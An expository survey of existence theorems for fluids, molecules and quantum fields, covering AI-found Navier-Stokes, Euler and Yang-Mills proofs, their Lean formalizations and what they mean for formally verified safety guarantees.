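The core and the calmer flow far outside it both satisfy the equations to leading order, but sustaining the motion in the ring between them would take an infinite force. OpenAI's construction fills the ring with pulses of rapidly oscillating motion. Their velocities average to zero around the ring, but they still transport momentum on average. For example, if outward-moving fluid rotates slightly faster than average and inward-moving fluid slightly slower, both carry rotation outwards. The pulses supply the missing momentum this way, drawing their energy from the surrounding shear, and the remaining external force is smooth.

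Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, replaced OpenAI's infinite series of corrections with a finite construction. They also showed that the force can be arbitrarily small if the fluid starts in motion instead of at rest, by restarting the flow just before the blowup and rescaling it. A verifier therefore cannot rule out blowup only by assuming that outside forces are weak.

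### Blow-up without any force

Removing the force makes the problem harder, because the starting flow alone must then produce the blowup. Thomas Hou and Jiajie Chen had already proved blowup without a force for the Euler equations, but only for a fluid inside a cylinder with a solid wall. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for the Euler equation*, which came out together with the Navier-Stokes proof, proves it without a wall, for a starting velocity that is smooth and vanishes outside a bounded region. Nearly 100 agents found the proof in about 50 hours.

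This proof also builds the flow in layers. A velocity ripple of amplitude A/k and frequency k has a gradient of up to A, so a fine ripple can have a steep gradient while barely moving the fluid. All the ripples have to be present at the start, when they are so faint that their sum is smooth. The gradient of each layer then amplifies the next, finer layer, and the gradients grow without limit as the breakdown approaches. On 20 November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a more readable proof of unforced Euler blow-up, which also has a Lean version.

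Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blow-up for the unforced Navier-Stokes equations at the same time, as Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof begins with a numerical approximation to a discretely self-similar flow, in which the pattern at certain moments is a smaller and faster copy of an earlier one. Self-similarity also helped Chen and Hou in their earlier work. By zooming in at the right rate, they could study the breakdown by examining the flow beforehand, when every quantity is still finite (Quanta Magazine, 2022).

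The approximation does not satisfy the equations exactly, so the second step is to prove that an exact solution lies close to it. A calculation of √2 shows the principle. The square of 1.414 is 1.999396, which is too small by 0.000604. If the true root is 1.414 + w, then 2.828w + w² = 0.000604. Because w² is so small, repeatedly solving for w gives values that converge to about 0.0002136, which proves that a root exists near 1.414. For a fluid, w is a whole flow, and 2.828 becomes an operator that describes how small disturbances of the approximate flow evolve. The proof requires showing that this operator has an inverse that is not too large compared with the error.

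Such an argument is only as reliable as its bounds on the numerical error. The abstract of a talk Buckmaster gave in July, posted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), says that interval arithmetic is how such numerical solutions are turned into proofs. Interval arithmetic calculates with intervals guaranteed to contain the true values instead of with single numbers. Tao calls the general strategy of the November proof clear but thinks the text still needs work before it is a properly written paper. The Lean version matters more while human readers are still working through the proof.

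### The Lean statements and the written proofs

According to its README, OpenAI's Lean repository *NavierStokesAndEuler* proves that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. A second theorem covers the periodic box, and a third covers the unforced Euler equations. A reader who accepts Lean's kernel and has checked that these statements mean what they appear to mean can accept the theorems without following the argument, which fills more than 200 pages in OpenAI's two papers.

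Lean checked only the formal proof, not the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean files and found several mismatches. In one case, the paper bounds m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they agree that the Lean files prove the theorem.

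They also show how easily such mismatches arise. They gave an AI model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factors. For an AI system that must prove an action safe, such a silent correction is harmless because only the final statement matters. It becomes a problem if an engineer reuses an intermediate estimate from the written proof.

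### Weak solutions that are not unique

A safety proof could try to avoid blow-up by reasoning about Leray's weak solutions, since these exist for all time. *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean* contains a machine-checked proof of Leray's theorem in all of space and in the periodic box. It does not prove that the solutions are smooth or unique, and other theorems show that they need not be unique. Albritton, Brué and Colombo constructed two different weak solutions that start at rest under the same force, although this force is singular at the first instant. Hou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Nonuniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to the unforced incompressible 3D Navier-Stokes Equation*, gave a computer-assisted proof that weak solutions can be nonunique even without a force.

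The unforced examples start from a flow that keeps its shape as it spreads, u = t^(−1/2)·V(x/√t). *On the non-uniqueness of solutions…, II* (2026) explains the mechanism using the logarithm of time, s = log t. In this variable, the flow V is stationary and the start of the motion lies infinitely far in the past. If V is unstable, a small disturbance grows like e^(as) for some positive a, which in ordinary time is t^a and is therefore zero at the start. The disturbed and undisturbed flows begin in exactly the same state and then separate, much as the particle on Norton's dome can either stay or slide.

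The starting velocity in these examples is infinite at one point. If the starting flow is smooth, Leray's solution is unique for as long as the smooth solution lasts, so multiple solutions can arise only from a blow-up onward. A safety proof that uses weak solutions after the blow-up would have to cover all of them.

### Proofs about a particular flow

The unforced blow-up theorem rules out any general guarantee that smooth starting data in three dimensions produce smooth flow. A proof about a pump or an aircraft wing must therefore establish that the particular flow in question stays smooth for as long as the proof needs it to. The blow-up theorems do not rule this out, because they establish breakdown only for some carefully constructed flows.

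A smooth Navier-Stokes flow under a smooth force can break down only if its maximum speed becomes infinite. To prove that the flow stays smooth until time T, it is enough to prove that its speed stays below some limit until then. For the Euler equations, it is enough to prove that the integral of the maximum vorticity over time stays finite. One way to prove either bound is to simulate the flow, bound how far the simulation is from satisfying the equations, and show that the true flow must stay close to the simulation.

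This works best over short times. The standard estimate allows the distance between the true and simulated flows to grow by a factor of e^(Gt), where G is the largest velocity gradient in the simulation. If G is 10 per second, the factor is about 22,000 after one second, and a precise enough calculation can still keep the error small. After ten seconds, the factor is about 10⁴³. Sharper estimates may give a smaller factor for a calm flow, but small differences do grow exponentially in a turbulent one, so a proof would have to aim for averages or upper limits instead of the exact motion.

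Blow-up is a failure of the equations, since real fluids consist of molecules and never move infinitely fast. OpenAI's vortex shows roughly where the equations would fail in water. If the constants in the construction are close to one, then 10⁻¹² seconds before the breakdown the core has a radius of about a nanometre, only a few molecules, and rotates at about 1,000 metres per second. The equations treat the fluid as continuous, which makes no sense at that size. They also treat it as incompressible, which is badly wrong near the speed of sound, about 1,500 metres per second in water. Long before the core reached that state, its low pressure would probably have made the water boil. A safety proof can exclude such flows by stating the speeds and sizes at which it assumes the equations hold, but it must also prove that the flow stays within those limits.

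## Existence theorems for atoms, molecules and chemistry

The Schrödinger equation governs molecules. If one ignores relativity, its existence theory is more complete than that of fluids or classical point particles. For any number of electrons and nuclei, solutions are unique and exist for all time. Computing them with a proved limit on the error is much harder, and nobody can do it for most molecules.

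### The Schrödinger equation

Quantum mechanics describes a set of particles by a wave function ψ, which assigns a complex number to every possible arrangement of their positions and spins. The squared size |ψ|² is the probability density of finding that arrangement, so its integral is 1. Functions whose squares have finite integrals form a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles. The length of ψ is ‖ψ‖, the square root of the integral of |ψ|². The law of motion is

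i ∂ψ/∂t = Hψ,

where H, the Hamiltonian, is the operator that represents energy. For electrons around fixed nuclei it is

H = −½ Σ Δⱼ − Σ Zₖ/|xⱼ − Rₖ| + Σ 1/|xᵢ − xⱼ|,

in units that set the electron's mass, its charge and the reduced Planck constant to 1. The first term is the kinetic energy of the electrons. The second is their attraction to nuclei with charges Zₖ at positions Rₖ, and the third is their repulsion from each other. Energies then come out in hartrees, and one hartree is about 27.2 electronvolts.

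Total probability stays at 1 only if H is symmetric, meaning ⟨φ, Hψ⟩ = ⟨Hφ, ψ⟩ for all wave functions φ and ψ to which H applies. But symmetry alone does not determine the motion. For example, a particle in a one-dimensional box of length L has H = −½ d²/dx². This H is symmetric on wave functions that vanish near the walls, but the formula does not specify what happens when the particle reaches a wall. One can require either ψ or its slope to be zero there. Both choices conserve probability, but the lowest energy is π²/(2L²) under the first and 0 under the second.

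A self-adjoint operator is a symmetric one that leaves no such choice open. By John von Neumann's criterion, a symmetric H is self-adjoint if, for some positive number κ, H + iκ and H − iκ each map the functions H acts on onto the whole Hilbert space. *Mathematical foundations of second quantization* (2026) assumes as an axiom that self-adjoint operators describe all observable quantities, but someone still has to prove that a particular H is self-adjoint.

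Once H is proved self-adjoint, the operator e^(−itH) carries any starting wave function to a unique later one for every time t. The operator preserves lengths, so two wave functions that start a distance d apart stay exactly d apart. Under the Picard-Lindelöf theorem, that distance could grow to as much as d·e^(Lt).

### Kato's theorem

Tosio Kato proved in 1951 that the Hamiltonian of every atom and molecule is self-adjoint. The proof is short, but von Neumann was telling young mathematicians around 1948 that the problem was impossibly hard, according to *Tosio Kato's Work on Non-Relativistic Quantum Mechanics* (Simon, 2017). Kato had already solved it by 1944, but a journal then lost the manuscript.

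The difficulty is the factor 1/r, which becomes infinite where two particles meet. Kato treated the Coulomb energy V as a disturbance of the kinetic energy A. The Kato-Rellich theorem guarantees that A + V is self-adjoint if

‖Vψ‖ ≤ a‖Aψ‖ + b‖ψ‖, with a < 1,

however large b is. To check this for V = 1/r, divide space at a small radius R. Outside, 1/r is at most 1/R, which only adds to b. Inside, 1/r has no upper limit, but the integral of its square over the ball is just 4πR. The wave function cannot be too concentrated there either, because its largest value is at most C(‖Δψ‖ + ‖ψ‖) for some constant C. The inner part of ‖Vψ‖ is therefore at most C√(4πR)·(‖Δψ‖ + ‖ψ‖), and choosing a small R makes a as small as one likes. The argument extends to many particles because each Coulomb term depends on the distance between only two of them.

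Confining an electron within a distance r of a nucleus requires a kinetic energy of roughly 1/(2r²), which outgrows the attraction Z/r as r shrinks. Classical point particles can be confined without this energy, which is why some of their solutions break down.

### Stability of matter

Kato's theorem applies to a gram of hydrogen as well as to one atom, but it does not show how the lowest energy depends on the amount of matter. Since N particles have about N²/2 pairs, one might expect an energy proportional to N², as *Legerdemain in Mathematical Physics* (2020) observes. Freeman Dyson and Andrew Lenard proved in 1967 that the energy of N electrons and M nuclei satisfies

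E ≥ −C(N + M),

where C depends only on the largest nuclear charge. This is the stability of matter. Their value of C was too large by a factor of about 10¹⁴. *The Role of the Exclusion Principle for Atoms to Stars* explains this as the loss of a factor of two on each of 40 pages. Elliott Lieb and Walter Thirring found a much simpler proof in 1975, with a constant of a realistic size.

Solovej's *Book review* (2011) of a textbook on the subject outlines a modern version, which combines two inequalities. Let ρ be the number of electrons per unit volume and d the distance from a point to the nearest nucleus. Lieb and Thirring proved that the kinetic energy is at least K∫ρ^(5/3) for some constant K, so electrons crowded together must have high kinetic energy. This depends on the Pauli exclusion principle, which prevents two electrons from occupying the same state. John Baxter proved the other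 inequality, that the Coulomb energy is at least −(2Z + 1)∫ρ/d, where Z is the largest nuclear charge. This bound replaces the interactions between all pairs of charged particles with one term per electron.

The remaining steps use only calculus. Near a nucleus, Kρ^(5/3) − (2Z + 1)ρ/d is at least −Cd^(−5/2), where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on ρ or d. The integral of d^(−5/2) over a ball around the nucleus is finite, so these regions together contribute at least a negative constant times M. Farther than R from every nucleus, 1/d is below 1/R, so the electrons there contribute at least −(2Z + 1)N/R.

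Dyson also showed that matter would not be stable without the exclusion principle. The energy would fall faster than in proportion to N, and adding particles would make an object smaller. If the energy scaled as −N^(7/5), pushing two identical stones together would release 32 percent of the energy released in forming both. Energy per kilogram would then depend on the amount of material, and engineering models that treat such quantities as material properties would have no basis. The linear bound does not explain why bulk matter forms crystals or changes phase, which is a harder problem.

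### The size of the state space

A wave function for ten electrons depends on 30 position coordinates. To compute with it, chemists restrict the electrons to a finite list of orbitals, which are wave functions for a single electron. If there are m places to put an electron, counting each orbital twice because of spin, then n electrons have "m choose n" possible arrangements, and describing the wave function takes one number for each.

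Water has 10 electrons. With 50 places for them, there are about 10¹⁰ arrangements, and storing the wavefunction ψ takes about 80 gigabytes. Caffeine has 102 electrons. With the same five places per electron, it has about 3 × 10¹⁰⁹ arrangements, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. These counts use a coarse list of orbitals, and a finer list would make them larger.

Some methods avoid storing all these numbers, but probably no fast method works for every case. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) concerns the lowest energy of electrons restricted to a given list of orbitals. QMA is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a quantum computer can quickly check a "yes" if given a suitable quantum state. It contains NP, the corresponding class for ordinary computers and written proofs. A QMA-complete problem is among the hardest in QMA.

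This matters for plans in which a powerful AI finds proofs that a simple program checks. If QMA is larger than NP, as most complexity theorists believe, then some true bounds on these energies have no short proof that an ordinary computer could check, and a more capable AI would not help with those. But the result covers only the worst cases, and the molecules that matter in practice may be easier. *The computational complexity of density functional theory* (2013) stresses that such results do not show where the difficult problems lie, and that numerical chemistry has had great success.

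### Density functionals

Most calculations in chemistry avoid the wave function by using density functional theory. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn showed in 1964 that the electron density ρ of a ground state, the state of lowest energy, determines the potential in which the electrons move, up to a constant. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. The lowest energy is the minimum over all densities of

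F[ρ] + ∫vρ,

where v is the potential due to the nuclei and F is a universal functional, the same for every molecule.

The difficulty remains because nobody has an explicit formula for F. *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (2007) proves that computing F accurately is QMA-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in QMA. It was still an open question in 2021 whether this holds for the ground-state densities of real molecules.

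Moving from continuous space to a lattice can also invalidate the theory's main theorem. Hohenberg and Kohn's argument requires a ground state that does not vanish throughout any region, but on a lattice the ground state can vanish for some arrangements of the particles. Marques, D'Amico and Pittalis (2026), in *AI-assisted formal proofs for static and time-dependent density functional theory on lattices*, study an example with two particles on the corners of a square, where different potentials share one ground state. They prove that such potentials have zero volume among all potentials for a broad class of lattice models, and all their theorems are checked in Lean. Apparently nobody had noticed that the same example contradicts a published theorem about the time-dependent theory.

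In practice, chemists split F into parts they can compute and a remainder, the exchange-correlation energy, which they approximate with one of many formulas. A calculation then has a numerical error, from using finitely many functions and stopping after finitely many steps, and a second error from the difference between the approximate formula and the true one. No general theorem bounds this second error.

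Even the numerical error is hard to bound. Bordignon, Cancès and colleagues (2024), in *Fully guaranteed and computable error bounds on the energy*, bounded it for convex (bowl-shaped) functionals. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so replacing it with a tangent gives a simpler problem whose lowest energy is a lower bound on the original's. They tested the bounds on a silicon crystal and a hydrogen fluoride molecule, with the exchange-correlation energy set to zero. The approximations that chemists use are not convex, so the bounds are no longer guaranteed for them, although they remained accurate for one silicon crystal.

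### Energies with proved bounds

Upper bounds on a lowest energy are easy to obtain, because the average energy of any trial wave function is at least as high as the true minimum. Lower bounds need more information. Let η be the average energy of the trial function and ε² the variance of its energy, and suppose that the second energy level is at least ζ, with ζ above η. An inequality due to George Temple, which Kato later extended, then gives

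E ≥ η − ε²/(ζ − η).

For hydrogen, the exact lowest energy is −0.5 hartree and the second level is −0.125. The trial function e^(−0.9r) has mean energy η = −0.495 and variance ε² = 0.0081, so the true lowest energy lies between −0.517 and −0.495. The closer trial function e^(−0.99r) narrows this to between −0.50021 and −0.49995. For other systems, someone must first prove a lower bound ζ on the second level. No algorithm can decide for every idealized infinite material whether there is a gap above the lowest energy.

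Helium has two electrons, and there is no exact formula for its energy. Norman Bazley proved in 1960 that the energy is at least −2.9037474 hartrees, and Liang (2026), in *Absence of binding for the helium anion*, proves that it is below −2.9022. Both bounds assume an infinitely heavy nucleus and ignore relativity, which affects the energy from about the fourth decimal place. The gap between them, 0.0015 hartree, is narrow by the standards of chemistry. But reaction rates depend exponentially on the energy barrier, so an uncertainty of that size in the barrier changes the predicted rate at room temperature by a factor of about five.

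Liang uses the helium bounds to prove that a helium atom cannot hold a third electron. Together with an older theorem of Lieb's, this means that helium's maximum is either two or four electrons. Ruling out three does not rule out four, because *The Ionization Problem in Quantum Mechanics* lists as open the question of whether a nucleus that binds N electrons must also bind N − 1. For atoms in general, an AI-written manuscript from OpenAI claims to prove that a nucleus of charge Z binds at most Z + C electrons, where C is the same for every element. It is part of the October 2026 release of mathematics that Xie (2026) surveys in *What the Machine Invented*, and most of that release came without a Lean proof.

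For molecules the bounds are much looser. *Explicit Two-Sided Eigenvalue Bounds for Schrödinger Operators with Singular Potentials* (Liu, 2026) gives a general method that divides space into small cells and yields both upper and lower bounds. For H₂⁺, which has two protons and one electron, a calculation with 4.72 million unknowns placed the electron's energy between −2.09 and −1.088 hartrees. The accepted value is −1.1026. With the protons' repulsion included, the upper bound shows that the molecule is more stable than a separate hydrogen atom and proton. But the bounds only place the strength of the bond between 2.4 and 30 electronvolts, and its actual value is about 2.8. Liu also used ordinary computer arithmetic, so a fully rigorous version must still account for rounding errors.

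### Proofs about drugs, catalysts and pathogens

A drug molecule has many more electrons than H₂⁺ and acts on proteins with thousands of atoms, in warm water. A proof about its effects would need assumptions beyond the Schrödinger equation, such as that the nuclei are fixed, that a chosen density functional is accurate to within some margin, and that the molecule takes only certain shapes. The margin would have to come from comparisons with experiments on similar molecules. It would usually be simpler to measure how strongly the drug binds to its target and use the measured range in the proof.

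The same applies to a catalyst in a chemical reactor. Engineers can measure the rates of the known reactions and the heat they release, and a verifier can then prove that the temperature stays below a limit for every rate within the measured ranges. This proof assumes the list of reactions is complete. If the list omitted a side reaction that releases heat, the theorem would not apply to the real reactor, and quantum chemistry currently has no practical way to prove that no such reaction exists.

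Even perfect quantum chemistry would leave most of a pathogen's danger unexplained, since the danger also depends on immune systems and on how people come into contact. Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesizer, which runs only with a proof that its product is safe, would need a definition of "safe" that a computer can check. One candidate is that no stretch of 200 letters in the ordered sequence comes within ten changes of any sequence on a list of known threats. A computer can prove this without any physics, but biologists would have to justify the list and the choice of ten changes, and a new pathogen that resembles nothing on the list would pass.

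## Existence theorems for quantum fields and gravity

The Schrödinger equation for a molecule assumes a fixed number of particles and ignores relativity, so it cannot describe an atom that emits light or a collision that creates new particles. Physicists use quantum fields to describe these processes and Einstein's general relativity to describe gravity. General relativity has had an existence theorem since 1952. Like the theorem for smooth fluids, it guarantees a solution only for a limited time. None of the quantum field theories behind the known forces had an existence theorem until October 2026, when OpenAI's models proved that Yang-Mills theory, the basis for the theory of the nuclear forces, exists in four-dimensional spacetime.

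### Quantum fields and the cutoff

A classical field, such as an electric field, has a value at every point and can be written as a sum of waves of every wavelength. In quantum mechanics, each wave fluctuates even in the state of lowest energy. The simplest case is a free field φ, whose waves pass through each other without effect. In units where the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant are 1, a wave with wavenumber k has frequency ω = √(k² + m²), where m is the mass of the field's particles. Its contribution to the average of φ² at a point is proportional to 1/(2ω). Waves with wavenumbers up to K together contribute about K²/(8π²), which grows without limit as K increases.

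The value of the field at a point is therefore undefined, and only its averages over small regions are defined. This is not a problem for a free field. But particles can affect each other only if the law contains products of fields at the same point, such as φ⁴, and these products are undefined too.

A cutoff avoids the problem. For example, replacing space and time with a lattice of points a distance a apart excludes waves shorter than 2a and makes every quantity finite. Physicists then shrink a while adjusting the constants in the law to keep the predictions for a few chosen measurements fixed, an adjustment called renormalization. The theory exists in the mathematical sense if its other predictions then approach definite limits that satisfy a list of axioms.

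### The Wightman and Osterwalder-Schrader axioms

Arthur Wightman wrote down the standard list of requirements for a quantum field theory in the 1950s. The states of the world form a Hilbert space, on which the symmetries of special relativity act. No state has negative energy, and exactly one state, the vacuum, looks the same to every observer. Averages of the field over small regions of spacetime are operators on this space, and applying them to the vacuum produces states that approximate any other state as closely as one likes. If no light signal can travel between two regions, the order of their operators makes no difference.

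These conditions are hard to check directly. Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader found an equivalent list in the 1970s by replacing time t with an imaginary time τ, where t = −iτ. This turns time into a fourth direction of space and the oscillating quantum weights into positive ones, so the theory becomes a probability distribution over fields. Its correlations, which are averages of products such as φ(x)φ(y), must stay the same under rotations and shifts of four-dimensional space. Distant regions must become independent, and the correlations must satisfy a bound on their growth.

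The least obvious axiom is reflection positivity. Take any quantity F that depends only on the field at positive τ, and let F′ be its mirror image at negative τ. The average of F′F must never be negative. For a single wave of frequency ω, the average of φ(τ₁)φ(τ₂) is e^(−ω|τ₁−τ₂|)/(2ω). If F is a sum of terms cⱼφ(τⱼ) with real cⱼ, the average of F′F is

(Σ cⱼe^(−ωτⱼ))²/(2ω),

which is a square and so cannot be negative. This axiom guarantees that the quantum theory has no negative probabilities after the return to ordinary time. Osterwalder and Schrader proved that any set of correlations satisfying their axioms comes from exactly one theory of Wightman's kind.

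*Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback et al., 2026) uses Lean to construct the free field in four dimensions, the simplest example of a quantum field theory, and to check a proof that it satisfies a variant of the Osterwalder-Schrader axioms. Its particles never interact, so the physics is trivial, but formalizing a harder theory requires the same definitions.

### Interacting fields in two, three and four dimensions

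The standard test case for interaction adds an energy λφ⁴/24 per unit volume, where λ sets the strength of the interaction. James Glimm, Arthur Jaffe, Edward Nelson and others constructed this theory in two spacetime dimensions by the early 1970s, and in three dimensions soon afterwards. In d dimensions, the strength of the interaction at a short length a is about λa^(4−d). In two or three dimensions, this strength approaches zero as the length does, so at short distances the field is almost free and the infinities are mild.

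In four dimensions the power of a is zero, and the outcome depends on slower, logarithmic effects. To a first approximation, the strength λ(L) that an experiment measures at a length L is related to the strength λ(a) at the cutoff by

1/λ(L) = 1/λ(a) + (3/16π²)·ln(L/a).

However large λ(a) is, λ(L) is below 52.6/ln(L/a), and this bound goes to zero as the cutoff a goes to zero. Removing the cutoff therefore seems to remove the interaction and leave a free field, a result physicists call triviality.

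Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved triviality in four dimensions in 2021. They wrote the correlations of the lattice theory in terms of random paths. The interaction between two pairs of points is at most proportional to the chance that a path joining one pair meets a path joining the other. Two random paths cross easily in a plane, but in four dimensions they almost always miss each other. The hard part was showing that the chance of a meeting goes to zero in four dimensions, where it falls only logarithmically. It falls much faster in five or more dimensions, where Aizenman and Jürg Fröhlich had already proved triviality in the early 1980s.

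The theorem covers a one-component field that interacts only with itself. The Higgs field has four components and interacts with other fields, so the theorem does not settle whether the Higgs field is trivial. Triviality is also a problem only if the cutoff must be removed. If the cutoff is 10¹⁷ times shorter than the length scale of the measurement, the logarithm is about 39, and λ can still be as large as 1.3 under the formula.

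### The divergent series of quantum electrodynamics

Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, gives the most accurate predictions in physics without any proof that the theory exists. Physicists write each prediction as a series in the fine-structure constant α, which is about 1/137 and measures the strength of electric forces. The first terms for the electron's magnetism, expressed as its relative excess over the value without quantum fields, are

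α/2π − 0.328(α/π)² + 1.18(α/π)³ − …

The first term gives 0.00116141, the first two give 0.00115964, and the first three give 0.00115965. Experiments also give 0.00115965, and adding terms extends the agreement to several more digits.

Freeman Dyson argued in 1952 that this series nevertheless diverges. If it converged for small positive α, it would also converge for small negative α, because power series converge on symmetric intervals. A negative α describes a world where like charges attract. In that world, one could create N electrons and N positrons from nothing and gather the electrons in one place and the positrons in another. Creating them takes energy proportional to N, and packing them into a fixed volume takes energy proportional to N^(4/3) because of the exclusion principle. But the attraction within each group releases energy proportional to N², so the total energy is negative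 for large enough N. The vacuum would decay into ever larger groups, leaving no well-behaved prediction for the series to converge to. Dyson's argument is physical reasoning rather than a proof, but physicists generally accept it.

A simple integral behaves the same way. Take the average of e^(−gx⁴) when x has a standard bell-curve distribution. For g = 0.01, its series begins 1 − 0.03 + 0.00525 − 0.00173. The terms shrink in size until the g⁷ term, which is about 0.0004, and then grow. The g²⁰ term is about 3.3, although the true average is less than 1. For negative g the integral is infinite, just as Dyson's vacuum is unstable for negative α. By a similar estimate, the terms of the electrodynamic series should start to grow only after roughly 137 terms, far more than anyone has calculated.

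For the integral, the error from stopping the series is provably smaller than the first omitted term, so a divergent series can still give an enclosure. Nobody has such a bound for quantum electrodynamics, because it would have to compare the series with an exact quantity that nobody has constructed. The theory probably shares the φ⁴ theory's problem too. A first approximation, using electrons alone, suggests that the strength of electric forces becomes infinite at an energy about 10²⁸⁰ times the electron's rest energy. A safety proof that relied on the first few terms would need to assume an error margin and support it with measurements.

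### Yang-Mills theory

Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed their theory in 1954. Its fields resemble the electromagnetic field, but they carry the charge to which they respond. Light beams pass through each other almost undisturbed, while the gluons that hold a proton together attract and deflect one another. Mathematically, the field A consists of matrices, and the field strength contains an extra term that measures how far they fail to commute:

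F_μν = ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ + [A_μ, A_ν].

In 1973 David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer discovered that this extra term reverses the behaviour of the φ⁴ theory. For N × N matrices, the strength g of the force at a short distance a satisfies, approximately,

1/g² = (11N/24π²)·ln(ℓ/a),

where ℓ is a fixed length, roughly the size of a proton when N = 3. As a shrinks, g goes to zero. This weakening is asymptotic freedom, and it is why physicists expected to be able to remove the cutoff without losing the interaction.

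Kenneth Wilson had a suitable lattice version by 1974. It assigns a matrix to each link between neighbouring points, and the product of the four matrices around a small square measures the field strength there. On a finite lattice, every prediction is an integral over finitely many matrices with bounded entries, so the theory exists. The open problem was to take the limit as the spacing goes to zero and the lattice grows to fill all of spacetime. Tadeusz Bałaban proved in the 1980s that some basic quantities stay bounded as the spacing shrinks in a finite box, but he did not construct the limiting theory.

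OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its research models had constructed pure Yang-Mills theory, which contains force fields but no matter particles, in continuous spacetime. The construction starts from the lattice and takes the limit to continuous spacetime. The models produced a first proof in September and finished a Lean version in October, according to Antipov (2026) in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*. Other people were also attempting the problem with AI, and Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge posted unfinished work, according to *Yang-Mills Exists* on the physicist's blog 4gravitons (2026).

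The announcement covered more than pure Yang-Mills theory, which the *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara calls a subproblem of a larger result on the existence of quantum chromodynamics and of completions of the Standard Model. Quantum chromodynamics adds quarks to the gluon fields, and the Standard Model covers all known particles and every force except gravity. A completion is a larger theory that agrees with the Standard Model at the energies people can reach and needs no cutoff. The Standard Model probably needs a completion because its electromagnetic and Higgs parts face the triviality problem. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) describes OpenAI's completion as a grand unified theory, in which the separate forces are parts of a single Yang-Mills force at very short distances.

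### The review of the proof

OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists, chaired by Gross, with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov as members. Lean had already checked the logic, so the committee concentrated on the statement. On 3 November, in the second of a series of short statements, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote that they were checking whether the Lean definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). On 9 November they announced that the proof would go online the next day, although part of the material was still missing (Lausson, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, 2026).

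The committee's assessment, published on 10 November, supports the claim that OpenAI's models constructed pure Yang-Mills theory in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues explain in their fourth statement, on 25 November, that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory is Yang-Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on.

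A correct existence theorem can be too weak. The free field satisfies all the axioms, so proving only that some theory satisfies them is uninteresting. The official description of the prize problem, by Jaffe and Edward Witten, therefore also requires the theory to behave at short distances as asymptotic freedom predicts. A safety theorem could be too weak in the same way if its world model satisfies every listed condition but describes a system other than the intended one.

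Antipov reports that the committee's members acknowledged that they did not fully understand the formally checked proof, which is so long that they used OpenAI's model Astra to study the code. The assessment also leaves open whether the infinite-volume limit is unique. The construction first places the fields in a finite box and then lets the box grow, and different ways of growing it might lead to different theories. For now, a proof about "the" Yang-Mills theory would have to cover every such limit.

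The results on quantum chromodynamics and the Standard Model have been checked less thoroughly. Many mathematicians had objected to the committee holding back proofs during review, and on 25 November it released all those it still had, marking each item as unassessed and listing known problems. It has also received several submissions about four-dimensional Yang-Mills theory from others. Until someone compares the formal statements about quarks with the physics, as the committee did for the pure theory, a verifier should not treat them as existence theorems for the strong force.

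### The mass gap

The Clay Institute's million-dollar problem requires a proof that the theory has a mass gap, as well as a proof that it exists. A theory has a mass gap if every state other than the vacuum has an energy of at least some fixed Δ > 0. For a single wave, the correlation falls off as e^(−ωτ), where ω is the energy needed to excite the wave. In general, a gap of Δ makes correlations fall off at least as fast as e^(−Δτ). Gluons have no mass, so the gap would have to come from their interaction. It would explain why nuclear forces have a short range while light travels across the universe.

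OpenAI's proof does not establish the gap. According to Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, the gap was still unproved on 1 December, although experiments and computer simulations both suggest that it exists. Even a complete solution would take time to win the prize, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, bases the award on correctness and on the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. The update discusses the Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis but not Yang-Mills.

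On a lattice with a fixed spacing, mathematicians can prove a gap when the force is strong. *lgt*, a Lean library completed in May 2026, contains such a proof for every dimension from two upwards. When the force is strong, the matrix on each link is almost random and its neighbours influence it only slightly. If the total influence on every link is below some q < 1, the effect of a change is multiplied by at most q at each step across the lattice, so correlations fall off exponentially.

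This argument fails in the continuum limit, which the prize problem requires. By asymptotic freedom, g must go to zero with the lattice spacing, so neighbouring links become tightly coupled and q is no longer below 1. Correlations must also extend over more lattice steps, because a fixed physical distance contains more of them. A proof for continuous spacetime would have to show that the gap, measured in physical units, does not go to zero with the spacing.

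### Calculating without an existence proof

Physicists calculated with these theories for half a century before anyone had constructed one. 4gravitons attributes this to well-tested approximations and simulation techniques, which make the exact theory unnecessary for most purposes. Wilson explained why these methods work. When one lowers the cutoff, the discarded short waves affect longer ones mostly by changing a few constants, such as masses and charges, which experiments measure anyway. The remaining effects shrink as a power of a/L, typically the square, where L is the length of interest.

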